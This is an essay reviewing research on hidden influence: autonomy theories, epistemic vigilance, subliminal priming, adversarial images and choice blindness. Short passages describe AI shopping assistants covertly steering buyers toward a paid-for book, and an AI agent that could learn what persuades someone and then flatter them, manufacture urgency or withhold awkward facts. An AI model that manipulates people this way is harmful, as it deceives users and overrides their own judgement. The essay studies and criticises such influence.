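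A separate argument is that hidden influence undermines autonomy. A robbery victim still believes that the wallet is hers, and she will call the police. When Iago persuades Othello that Desdemona is unfaithful, Othello takes the belief for his own conclusion and judges everything else by it, so her denials sound like lies. He no longer has an independent view from which to correct the mistake. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, accept that online manipulation can cost people money but call its challenge to autonomy the "deeper, more insidious harm".

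### Telling one's own beliefs from implanted ones

The autonomy argument needs a way to tell which beliefs and desires are a person's own. Harry Frankfurt proposed one for desires in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). People have desires about their desires. For example, one drug addict wishes his craving did not move him, while another is glad of his. Both take the drug, but only the second wants to be moved by his craving. Gerald Dworkin similarly held that autonomous people identify with the desires they act on. In both of these endorsement accounts, whether a desire is a person's own depends on whether the person endorses it.

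Hyun (1999) argues in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* that appealing to higher-order desires doesn't guarantee autonomy, because a thorough manipulator could produce both a desire and the person's endorsement of it. Dworkin's early work also required people to come to identify with a desire independently, for example without deception or hypnotic suggestion, but that requirement needs a further account of which influences undermine independence. Asking whether a desire fits the rest of someone's values doesn't solve the problem either. John Christman points out in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that brainwashing could give a person a perfectly coherent set of desires, and that she might continue to develop her life along the same lines without further interference.

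Christman's own account is historical, meaning that it looks at how a desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions, which come to this:

- the person did not resist the desire's development when attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
- her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection;
- her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

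The first condition covers hidden influence because it depends on what the person would have done if she had been watching. Robert Young's simpler test, suggested in 1980, was whether someone still identifies with a desire after learning what produced it. Christman objects that severe conditioning could make its victim keep endorsing the desire even then. Christman's second condition is meant to exclude such cases, but he must then say which factors inhibit reflection.

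Christman leaves open whether his account applies to beliefs. If it does, one test may be whether a person would reject a belief on learning how it arose. Suppose the bookshop customer learns of the publisher's payment only after reading and enjoying the thriller. She now has better grounds for believing it is gripping than she had before, but the publisher still steered her. Some buyers in chatbot experiments kept their choices after being told about the steering, but this alone does not show whether they had good reasons or were just reluctant to change.

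People also reject true beliefs because they dislike the source. A voter who learns that a sound argument about flood defences came from a party she despises may reject it and end up worse informed. The test measures whether a belief meets her standards for sources, which may be poor.

The test also does not single out hidden influence. A man whose teachers openly drilled him in a sect's doctrines may reject them once he thinks about how he learned them. Someone whose friend discreetly left a good book on the table may be grateful. On a historical account, the first influence threatens autonomy more than the second, even though only the second was hidden.

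The claim that an implanted belief leaves a person unable to correct it is also too general. Someone who buys a thriller because of a false impression can still recognise that the second chapter is dull. Othello is worse off because his false belief is about the honesty of the person best placed to correct him. Gaslighting does even more damage and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, may make its target more vulnerable to further manipulation. The autonomy argument is persuasive about influences like these, which lead people to distrust what could correct their mistakes, but much less so about a single mistaken preference.

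### Defences that need no noticing

The first premise, that people must notice influence to resist it, conflicts with a well-known theory of how people handle what others tell them. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) claim that humans have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation. They compare this vigilance to walking down a crowded street. Walkers trust strangers not to barge into them, but also monitor where everyone is going, usually unconsciously, and pay closer attention when someone looks careless or aggressive.

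Some of these mechanisms assess whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, while others assess the content of what is said. To understand a remark, a listener calls up related beliefs, and those beliefs may contradict it. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you that he is 22. You also know that medical training takes many years, so you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil's job. You can do this without suspecting that Lucy wants to mislead you.

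The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues proposed that people accept what they hear automatically and reject it only with further effort. In one experiment, they showed participants statements supposedly about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. If acceptance is automatic, a distracted person has little defence against a false claim.

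Sperber and colleagues reply that nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star, so the participants had no reason to make the effort. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran similar experiments in 2005 with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and did not find automatic acceptance. The view that people are trusting until circumstances call for scrutiny also has a logical problem, because people could hardly recognise those circumstances without already being somewhat vigilant.

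Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, argues in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021) that such mechanisms lead people to reject messages that clash with what they already believe. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* agrees that critics have exaggerated human gullibility, but doubts that vigilance makes deception rare and unsuccessful. That doubt is reasonable, because Sperber and colleagues themselves report that people find it hard to detect lies from a speaker's behaviour, even after training and even when the liar is three years old.

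Checks on content depend on what people already know, so they protect people least on unfamiliar subjects. The claim that a thriller is gripping contradicts nothing the book buyer believes, and the assistant seems well-meaning. These checks also lead people to reject true messages that conflict with their mistaken beliefs. And they can't detect an influence that makes no claim, such as slow music that keeps shoppers in a store.

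Habits can protect people in some of these cases. Someone who always gets three quotes for a roof repair limits the influence of a dishonest builder without suspecting him. Someone who waits a day before any large purchase gives a sales pitch time to wear off. People need to notice a particular influence to resist it deliberately, but they can resist it in other ways without noticing it. Noticing an influence may also fail to help, as in Klenk's example of Zaire and the baby adverts.

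### Complaint and repetition

The premise about complaint is better supported for online influence than for other kinds. Jongepier and Klenk observe in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* that the internet has few equivalents of Emilia, who eventually exposes Iago in *Othello*. We often cannot tell whether anyone has manipulated us online, and it is even harder to tell who did. Jongepier and Klenk add that people typically respond with confusion, powerlessness or indifference, whereas a human manipulator would have made many of them angry. If that is right, people will not always complain about an influence even when they can see it.

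Emilia was not Iago's intended victim, however. Journalists, regulators, rival sellers and unhappy employees can all complain about an influence that its targets miss, so a manipulator has to hide it from them too. Repeating a trick generally raises the risk of exposure. If each use carries an independent 1% chance of being exposed, the chance that the trick stays secret through *n* uses is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 uses and 5% for 300. The real chance of exposure is unknown and will vary from use to use.

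People are less likely to discover hidden influence when the information is tailored, meaning selected or worded for one person using data about them. Neighbours who receive different messages cannot easily compare them, and an investigator may need records that only the sender holds.

Concealment may also remove a deterrent. *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (Sperber, 2013) argues that hearers' vigilance is largely what keeps speakers honest. If so, speakers who expect nobody to catch them have less reason to be honest. This is a better reason to fear hidden influence than the claim that nobody can resist it. Even if concealment made each attempt at influence weaker, it could do harm by making attempts more common.

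### The cost of concealment

Hiding an influence rules out some powerful methods. A threat works only if the victim understands it, and a bribe works only if the recipient knows what to do in return. Someone who wants to escape attention may also have to avoid urgency and strong claims. In at least one experiment with sales chatbots, concealment reduced persuasion. Field studies of stealth persuasion have also found weak effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Phillips used a large body of evidence to argue that some advertising is manipulative but that critics vastly overestimate its power.

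Open influence can do great harm. Klenk discusses Moti Gorin's example of two colleagues competing for a promotion, one of whom is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, making no secret of his aim. She can see what he is doing throughout, but after a stressful event she relapses, begins to miss work and loses the promotion. On a larger scale, a government can openly imprison its critics and ban their books.

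A defender of the argument could reply that open oppression provokes opposition, so hidden influence lasts longer and does more harm in the end. This may be true in some cases, but fear can suppress opposition for decades, and a hidden influence may wear off or lose out to a competitor's message before anyone thinks of opposing it. The harm depends on how many people an influence reaches, how much it changes their behavior, and what results, and concealment alone doesn't determine any of these.

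### How much thought is hidden anyway

An influence isn't wrong just because people are unaware of it, since almost every choice is shaped by influences the chooser doesn't notice. In a study by Willis and Todorov that Sperber and colleagues describe, people judged the trustworthiness of strangers from photographs of their faces. Judgments made after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with judgments made without a time limit. Presumably few of the participants could have said what in a face had influenced them, but nobody had manipulated them.

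Sunstein objects that it is unclear what an influencer must reveal for an influence not to be hidden. A government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets does not explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum answer that people can choose competently without knowing such details if they can rely on reasonable assumptions, and that hidden influence defeats those assumptions. A smoker, for example, can guess that health officials want to discourage her and that the pictures are supposed to disgust her.

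This is a good answer, but it changes the objection. The book buyer assumed that the assistant was giving her disinterested advice, and the publisher exploited that assumption. Her complaint now resembles a complaint about deception, and it no longer depends on whether she was aware of everything that affected her choice, which nobody is.

### Relying on other people

The autonomy argument also appeals partly to the ideal of thinking for oneself. John Locke wrote that other people's opinions, floating in our brains, make us "not one jot the more knowing", even when they are true. Thomas Reid, by contrast, held that people are entitled to believe what others tell them. Nobody can check everything, so being unable to trace a belief to its origins cannot by itself be a loss of epistemic autonomy.

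Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that a self-governing person will often defer to others. Roughly, I should accept someone's authority on a question if I am more likely to form beliefs that survive my own conscientious reflection by deferring to them than by working out the answer myself. The authority's belief then replaces my reasons instead of being weighed alongside them, so a patient who accepts a specialist's diagnosis does not weigh it against his own hunch.

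Jennifer Lackey objects that such deference leaves people exposed to what she calls the predatory expert. If they have set their own reasons aside, they may have no way to notice that an authority is abusing their trust. Zagzebski can reply that people still reflect on whether to trust the authority. But they need evidence to do that, and a skilled manipulator controls much of it.

In *Bad Beliefs* (2021), Neil Levy argues that people reasonably form beliefs by responding to signs of what others think and who is competent. When fake experts and journals that imitate real ones pollute the information environment, people who reason well can reach false conclusions. Levy also argues that many nudges give people reasons. A default pension plan, for instance, looks like a recommendation, and people may respond to it as one without realising. If so, an influence can engage someone's reason without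 being noticed, and what matters is whether the implied recommendation is sincere and well informed.

Levy would rather clean up the information environment than train everyone to be suspicious. Cleaning it up would spare people many false alarms. But someone has to decide what counts as pollution, and the public would then depend on that person's judgment too.

C. Thi Nguyen's "Hostile Epistemology" (2023) argues that people have too little time to examine everything, so they need shortcuts, which an environment can exploit whether or not anybody designed it to. In "The Seductions of Clarity" (2021), Nguyen argues that people treat the feeling of having understood something as a signal to stop investigating. A conspiracy theory that explains everything can produce this feeling, as can a simple score for something complicated. The people misled can see the theory or the score, and fail to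 notice only that they have stopped thinking too soon.

For Zagzebski, protection comes from reflecting on whom to trust, while Levy thinks individuals can do little in a polluted environment. Nguyen's work raises a problem for careful people in particular, because even they must stop checking somewhere, and a manipulator can target that point. Hidden influence is therefore worrying when it corrupts the signs people use to choose their sources. But open propaganda can corrupt the same signs, for example by telling followers that every outside source is lying.

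### Resistance, effectiveness and wrongness

People who call hidden influence the most dangerous kind may mean that it is harder to resist, more effective or morally worse than other kinds. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

The disclosure test, run as a randomised experiment, can show whether hidden influence is harder to resist. Comparing people who noticed the influence with people who did not is not enough, because those who noticed may have been more sceptical or better informed from the start. The experiment should also let participants consult other sources, so that it includes defences that do not depend on noticing the influence.

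Whether hidden influence is more effective depends on what it is compared with. In a hypothetical example, a concealed sales pitch changes the choices of 8 customers in 100, the same pitch changes only 2 when the seller discloses it, and an openly advertised discount changes 20. The concealed pitch is harder to resist than the disclosed one, but the discount is the most effective. A fair test would compare the hidden method with the best open method available for the same purpose. To test the claim about unlimited repetition, researchers would also have to follow people for months or years, because one session cannot show whether the effect accumulates or fades.

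Measuring how strongly an influence changes people's minds cannot show that hidden influence is more wrong than open influence, since a lecture that changes every listener's mind may be blameless. Surveys can show which influences people resent, but not whether their resentment is justified. Relevant facts include what harm resulted, what the target reasonably assumed and whether she would have objected.

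Philosophers disagree about how much those facts matter. Sarah Buss argues that the duty not to manipulate has little to do with autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she reasons that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that an autonomous person would not reject all manipulation, since courtship involves much of it. One reply is that false information can stop people from achieving goals they have chosen for themselves, which is plausibly a loss of autonomy.

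Sophie Gibert holds that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. On this view, the book buyer has a complaint only if the publisher infringed one of her rights, perhaps a right to know who had paid for the advice. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would say she has a complaint even if she would have bought the same thriller anyway, because the publisher interfered with how she made up her mind.

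## Laboratory experiments with stimuli people cannot see or hear

The popular fear of subliminal advertising goes back to a press conference that James Vicary, an American market researcher, held on 12 September 1957. According to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, Vicary said he had spent six weeks that summer flashing "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto a cinema screen in Fort Lee, New Jersey, for three milliseconds every five seconds while audiences watched *Picnic*. He claimed that Coca-Cola sales rose by 18.1% and popcorn sales by more than half.

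Vicary never published the experiment in a scientific journal, and it had no control group. Other researchers tried and failed to replicate it, and he eventually admitted that he had made up the results to rescue his struggling firm. Huestegge writes in *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?* that the story influenced legislation in several countries. *Subliminal Priming*, a 2018 review, still reports the invented sales figures as findings.

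### How a masked prime works

Vicary's dishonesty does not settle whether unseen words can affect people. Psychologists usually study this with masked primes. A prime is a stimulus that may change how someone responds to the next one, the target. A mask is a meaningless pattern that appears in the same place just before or after the prime and stops people from seeing it. Greenwald, Draine and Abrams (1996), in *Three Cognitive Markers of Unconscious Semantic Activation*, showed students this sequence:

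1. a string of consonants, for 100 milliseconds;
2. the prime, such as "bomb" or "happy", for 17, 33 or 50 milliseconds;
3. a second string of consonants, for 17 milliseconds;
4. the target, such as "kiss", which the student had to classify as pleasant or unpleasant.

The students had to answer about half a second after the target appeared, which was too fast for them to be very accurate, so a prime with the opposite meaning could cause extra mistakes. To check their awareness, the students tried to identify the masked stimuli in later trials without the time pressure, for instance by saying whether each was a word or a row of alternating X's and G's.

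The masked words affected the students' answers only very briefly. The effect was strong when the target began 67 milliseconds after the prime and weak once the gap exceeded about 100 milliseconds, so it would weaken long before anyone could walk to a popcorn counter. Visible primes still worked after 400 milliseconds. They lost some of their influence immediately after a trial in which prime and target had clashed, but masked primes did not, which suggests that the students retained nothing from the masked primes. In the University of Washington's *UW psychologists develop first reproducible method showing subliminal messages can influence behavior* (1996), Greenwald calls unconscious cognition "a pretty dumb but fast processor".

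### Subjective and objective thresholds

Whether a prime counts as unseen depends on how researchers test awareness. A prime is below the subjective threshold if people say they saw nothing. It is below the objective threshold if they do no better than chance when made to choose between possible answers. Chance performance is 50% correct with two equally likely options, or a d′ of zero.

A stimulus can fall between the two thresholds, as the added line did for many of the people Nartker and colleagues tested. Response bias led some of them to say they had not noticed the line, and a forced choice largely removes that bias.

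But the objective threshold may be too strict. If unconscious perception can guide a guess, someone may guess correctly without experiencing anything. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, argue that people's own reports are sometimes the best evidence of what they experience. Both thresholds matter to whether people can detect an influence. A shopper who would deny seeing a flashed word will not complain about it, even if she could do better than chance in a laboratory test.

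It is also hard to prove that people are performing at chance. Someone who can identify 55% of the stimuli will average 22 correct answers in 40 trials, compared with 20 for someone guessing, and a difference that small is easily lost in random variation. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes a meta-analysis of 67 experiments on whether people learn repeated visual layouts without realising it. None of the experiments found statistically significant awareness, but the combined results showed a small but clear awareness effect of 0.16 standard deviations. The average experiment had only about a 20% chance of detecting real awareness.

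### Self-help tapes

Makers of self-help tapes promised much more than a slight change in how quickly people sort words. The National Academies' *Subliminal Self-Help* describes a cassette called *Building Self-Confidence*, on which listeners hear only surf and distant gulls. According to its brochure, the surf covers dozens of encouraging statements such as "I am a secure person", each repeated hundreds of times in an hour.

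Greenwald and three other researchers tested commercial tapes of this kind in *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (1991). They recruited 237 people who wanted a better memory or higher self-esteem and had them follow the manufacturers' instructions for a month. Some tapes carried the wrong label, so a person who thought she had a memory tape might have been listening to a self-esteem tape, and neither the participants nor the experimenters dealing with them knew which labels were wrong.

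Neither kind of tape had its advertised effect. Memory and self-esteem scores rose slightly whichever tape participants had used, and more than a third believed they had improved in whichever of the two was on the label. Testimonials from satisfied customers are therefore poor evidence that hidden messages work. *Subliminal Messages for Increasing Self-Esteem* compares four groups, one of which listened only to music, and also attributes the benefits of such tapes to a placebo effect.

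These results suggest that the tapes don't work, but they are weaker evidence about unheard speech in general. A manufacturer may record a sentence so quietly under the sound of surf that the ear doesn't pick it up at all, in which case there is no stimulus to have an effect.

### A brand of iced tea

In *Beyond Vicary's fantasies* (2006), Karremans, Stroebe and Claus tried to steer people towards Lipton Ice, a brand of iced tea. According to Mind Power News' *Subliminal Advertising May Work After All* (2009), 61 volunteers counted how often a lower-case b turned up in strings of capital Bs. During the task, the words "Lipton Ice" flashed 25 times for one group, while the other got the scrambled letters "Npeic Tol". Everyone then chose between Lipton Ice and Spa Rood, a mineral water that the researchers considered equally well known and thirst-quenching.

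The hidden brand name increased the choice of Lipton Ice only among thirsty people, and a second experiment found the same. In *Subliminal priming and persuasion*, Strahan, Spencer and Zanna had earlier found a similar limit. Hidden words about thirst made a drinks advertisement more persuasive to people who were already thirsty. If these results are right, a hidden word can strengthen or direct a wish someone already has, but the results give no reason to think it can create one.

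In a later experiment in a simulated shop, Smarandescu and Shimp (2015), in *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*, found that a hidden brand name influenced thirsty people who chose a drink straight away. The effect disappeared when people chose 15 minutes after the flashes, which is less time than many people take to get to a shop after seeing an advertisement.

*Who does Red Bull give wings to?* (2015) tested about 140 people online. Those shown the hidden words "Red Bull" rated their desire for the drink at 3.41 on average, compared with 2.57 for those shown the scrambled version "Lde Ublr", a difference of roughly 0.38 standard deviations. The study measured stated desire, not purchases. Participants used their own computers, so the researchers could not control exactly how long the words stayed on the screen.

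Experiments with larger samples give weaker support for an effect. Huestegge's first experiment, with 230 people, gave some hints that a hidden drink brand affected choices. The second found no effect in 146 people, all of them in the high-thirst condition, where an effect should have been easiest to find.

A warning may be enough to protect people even when the effect does occur. The Psychologist describes a 2013 experiment by Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues, including Karremans, in which people who knew about the hidden advertising seemed to resist it. They could not have spotted the words, so they may have resisted by thinking harder about the choice or by trusting less whatever came to mind. The connection between the warning and the choice was obvious here, so a vaguer or earlier warning might protect people less.

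### The case against unconscious influence

Newell and Shanks reviewed several areas of research on decision making and found little convincing evidence of unconscious influence. They conclude that if such influences exist, their effects are limited and narrow. They discuss subliminal priming only briefly, and most of the work they criticise uses stimuli that people can see. Their main complaint is that experimenters often rely on poor tests to conclude that people are unaware, and it applies to both kinds of research.

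McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, accept the criticism only of an intelligent unconscious that makes sophisticated decisions. They worry that careless readers will conclude that unconscious influences do not and could not exist. A masked word's effect on how people sort the next word lasts a tenth of a second and is limited enough to be consistent with both positions.

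A more specific objection concerns how researchers exclude participants who saw the prime. The Red Bull experiment dropped the few people who reported the brand name. Researchers sometimes go further and analyse only the people who scored at or below chance on an awareness test, assuming that they were all unaware. Shanks shows why people selected this way may still have been aware of the prime.

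Every test score is partly luck. Someone who saw a few of the primes may score zero on the awareness test by bad luck, so a study that keeps only low scorers will include people like this. Their bad luck does not carry over to the separate measure of priming, so they score closer to the average there. This is regression to the mean, which is also why the sons of very short men tend to be taller than their fathers.

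Shanks's simulation has 200 imaginary people, each with some amount of knowledge S of the primes. S varies around an average of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and it drives both scores:

priming = 100 S + 30 e₁

awareness = 0.3 S + e₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are independent random errors with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model has no separate unconscious process, so if everyone's S were zero, average priming and average awareness would both be zero. Yet when Shanks selected the people who scored zero or less on awareness, their average priming was 64, against 101 for the whole group. A researcher who did not know how the data were generated would have reported a strong unconscious effect.

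The size of the problem depends on r, the correlation between the two scores. If both are in standard deviations from their averages, then

expected priming = r × awareness

In the simulation, the correlation (r) between awareness and priming is 0.28, so people who are 1.3 standard deviations below average on awareness should be only about 0.36 standard deviations below average on priming. If the awareness test were no better than tossing a coin, r would be zero and the "unaware" group would show as much priming as everyone else.

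Greenwald and colleagues fitted a line to all participants' scores instead of selecting participants in this way. They used the line to estimate priming at zero visibility, and the estimate was above zero for all three prime durations. Random error can bias this method too, because it flattens the line. If average visibility is above zero, flattening raises the estimate at zero. In Shanks's model, which contains no unconscious influence, such a line would still put priming at about 92 at an awareness score of zero. How much this matters in a real experiment depends on how reliable the visibility test is.

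The effects of masked primes faded much faster than those of visible primes, which is better evidence for Greenwald's conclusion. If masked primes worked only because students glimpsed them, one might expect both effects to fade at the same rate. But Greenwald and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of visible words might fade just as fast if a mask followed the words.

Researchers still disagree about how many published findings regression explains. Asael Sklar and his colleagues used simulations in *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing* (2021) to argue that Shanks's approach overestimates the number. *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* defends the original criticism. *How (not) to demonstrate unconscious priming* (2024) reports new data with primes of various durations and shows that whether the priming looks unconscious depends heavily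 on the method of analysis. Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer raise a similar objection to keeping only the trials on which a participant reports seeing nothing, since people may still be quite good at identifying the stimulus on those trials.

A simulation shows that an artefact can produce a result, but not that it did so in a given experiment. Anyone who claims that an influence was unconscious still has to prove it. The safest evidence comes from primes so faint that the whole group, with nobody excluded, performs at chance on a test of whether they can perceive the primes, provided the test is long enough to detect awareness.

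### Slightly altered pictures

Small changes to the pixels of a picture can make an artificial neural network misidentify what it shows, such as calling a bear a truck. Two teams, with several members in common, tested whether these altered pictures, known as adversarial examples, also affect people.

To make a picture of a dog look more like a cat to a network, a program calculates how a slight change to each pixel would alter the network's probability of answering "cat". It moves every pixel one small step in the helpful direction and repeats the process:

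new picture = clip[old picture + α × sign(∇ log P(cat))]

Here ∇ means calculating the helpful direction, α is the step size, and "clip" keeps each pixel within a set distance, ε, of its original value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255. Both teams altered their pictures to fool several networks at once, because changes that fool several networks are more likely to fool another one, and perhaps a person.

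In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) set ε at 32, deliberately large enough for people to notice the alterations. Their 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of masks, and then chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". The comparison pictures carried the same alteration flipped upside down, which has almost no effect on a network. People's error rates were between 4 and 9 percentage points higher with the targeted alterations than with the upside-down ones.

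To test whether the alterations only made the pictures harder to recognise, the team also showed pictures for which both answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog" in a session where people chose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the targeted answer more than half the time, so the alterations were influencing which answer they chose. With unlimited time, people could generally say what the pictures showed.

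Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used much smaller changes, with ε between 2 and 16, and set no time limit. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people compared two versions of the same picture. In one experiment, a person might see two versions of an omelette picture, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and have to say which looked more like a cat. If the alterations had no influence, the answers would split evenly.

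People chose the version the networks favoured about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance, averaged over all sizes of alteration. In the experiment with two competing alterations, they chose it on 52% of trials at the smallest size, while a neural network not used to make the pictures chose it on 85.3%. For a choice between two pictures shown together, the sensitivity measure d′ is √2 × z(share correct), which gives 0.07 for the people and 1.48 for the network.

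The changes to the pictures in these experiments were not necessarily invisible. Veerabadran and colleagues note that a limit on pixel changes does not stop people from detecting them, and in one control test the targeted pictures looked more distorted than the comparison ones. People may still miss the alteration's meaning. For example, they might see a little noise on a picture of an omelette without knowing that it makes them think of a cat.

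The effect also depends on the experiment's design. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, a 2020 study of other kinds of fooling images, found that agreement between people and networks fell almost to chance after the researchers controlled for superficial clues, such as colour, and for the answer choices.

Newer methods produce much stronger effects. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used networks trained to withstand adversarial changes to find image alterations that strongly changed what people reported seeing. Random alterations of the same overall size made little difference. But an alteration can be small by a mathematical measure and still add something visible. In *L-WISE* (2024), a related method for helping people learn to classify pictures added what looks like an extra antelope to the foreground of one image.

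Elsayed and colleagues suggest that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make the politician seem less trustworthy. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that a weak effect could matter across a large population, since a program can alter pictures automatically. But they tested resemblance to things such as cats and bottles, and leave open whether the method can affect trust, let alone votes.

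### Why use subliminal means at all?

An AI system that negotiates prices could in principle flash hidden words at a buyer. Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?*, an August 2026 response to a paper that raised a similar concern, questions whether this would be worthwhile. It cites an older meta-analysis that found a correlation of only 0.059 between subliminal advertising and consumer choice. If half of all shoppers are shown a hidden message and half of all shoppers choose a certain brand, a correlation of that size means that about 53% of those shown the message choose the brand, compared with 47% of the others. The essay adds that later positive results depend on restrictive conditions and are not robust.

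The assistants in the bookshop experiment had a far larger effect using words that every buyer could read, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison. With visible text, an assistant can also give reasons, mention a price and answer questions, which is impossible with a word flashed for 20 milliseconds. According to Replication Index, the more credible danger is an AI agent that learns which arguments appeal to a particular person and then flatters that person, creates urgency or leaves out awkward facts.

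Subliminal messages are not especially good at concealing an advertiser's intent. An investigator who finds a hidden slogan has proof of what the advertiser was trying to do, whereas a shop assistant who praises one brand could be sincere.

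## Laboratory experiments on whether people know what moved them

People sometimes cannot report the effect of something in plain view, which is more surprising than being unable to report the effect of a masked word they never saw. Nisbett and Wilson invited passers-by in a shop to take part in what looked like a consumer survey. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked which pair was the best quality, and 52 people chose one.

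People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. When interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned its position. Asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought they had misunderstood the question or that the interviewer was mad.

Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, while failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. It also appeared when 378 people judged four different nightgowns. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers like to look at everything before choosing, which favours whatever they see last.

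### Explanations from plausible theories

Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it, not by remembering how they made it. Someone explaining a choice of stockings would therefore cite the knit, weave or sheerness, which are plausible reasons for liking them, rather than their place on a table. Similarly, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people may only have considered why anyone enjoys parties and then checked that his worst enemies weren't there, though this may feel to him like introspection.

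If this is right, people should also name plausible causes that had no effect. In one study, students read a passage from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. In another study, a power saw ran outside a room where students were watching a film. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

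Outsiders should also be able to explain a choice as well as the person who made it. Nisbett and Bellows had women read a job applicant's file and judge her. Five details in the file varied, such as whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers then said how each detail had affected their judgments, while other people guessed the effects without seeing a file. For judgments of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. For judgments of how much they liked her, the readers' reports correlated at −0.31 with the true effects, and the outsiders did about as badly. Critics later reanalysed the data and concluded that the readers had some access to their own mental processes.

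Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that another cause may have mattered more to them. They also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often people are wrong in daily life.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tests whether people know what caused a decision, whereas introspection is about the decision process itself. A shopper might truthfully report that the rightmost pair felt softest, without knowing that any pair in that position would have felt softest to her. Her reason would then be partly right. This is a good defence of introspection, but a shopkeeper can still influence her choice by putting a particular pair on the right, and she will notice only that it feels soft.

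### Swapped photographs

The stocking study shows that position influenced the group, but not that it influenced any particular shopper. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complain that no research programme had continued Nisbett and Wilson's famous work. Their own method can catch individuals giving reasons for a choice they did not make. The first version, which Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) describe in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick:

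1. The experimenter holds up photographs of two women, and the participant points to the one he finds more attractive.
2. The experimenter lays the photographs face down and slides one across the table. It is a hidden copy of the photograph the participant rejected.
3. The participant picks it up and explains why he chose it.

Each of 120 people saw 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenter made a swap in three of the pairs. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% if everything they reported in interviews afterwards is counted. The researchers call the failure to notice a swap "choice blindness". It was no more common with similar faces than with dissimilar ones.

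Some of the reasons people gave could apply only to the wrong photograph, such as dark hair when the woman they had chosen was blonde. Others fitted only the original, such as a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices as detailed, emotional and confident as those of real ones. This similarity is weak evidence that people make up their reasons for real choices too, because many of the remarks were general enough to fit either face.

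The experimenters also described the trick as a hypothetical experiment to the participants who had noticed nothing. Of these, 84% thought they would have noticed a swap.

### Reversed opinions

Few people care much about which stranger's face they prefer, so the same group also tested moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a clipboard. When participants turned the first page over the back of the clipboard, a lightly glued slip stuck there and came off the page, revealing altered statements underneath. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that governments should be allowed to.

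Each person read out and discussed two reversed statements. Participants either corrected the reversal or said afterwards that they had noticed it in 47% of cases, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Independent raters who did not know the original answers agreed that 53% of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their own view at least once. People were more likely to notice a reversal when they held a strong opinion, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals where they had originally chosen the most extreme answer.

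Before a Swedish general election, researchers altered participants' answers to a political survey. According to Washington Monthly's *how persuadable are voters* (2013), participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted the altered overall score. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports that 48% were then willing to consider switching between the left and right coalitions, while ordinary polls found at most 10% open to a switch. But considering a switch is still far from voting for the other side. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* describes a similar experiment in Argentina, in which people detected 40% of 131 altered answers and nobody who had named a preferred presidential candidate changed their vote intention.

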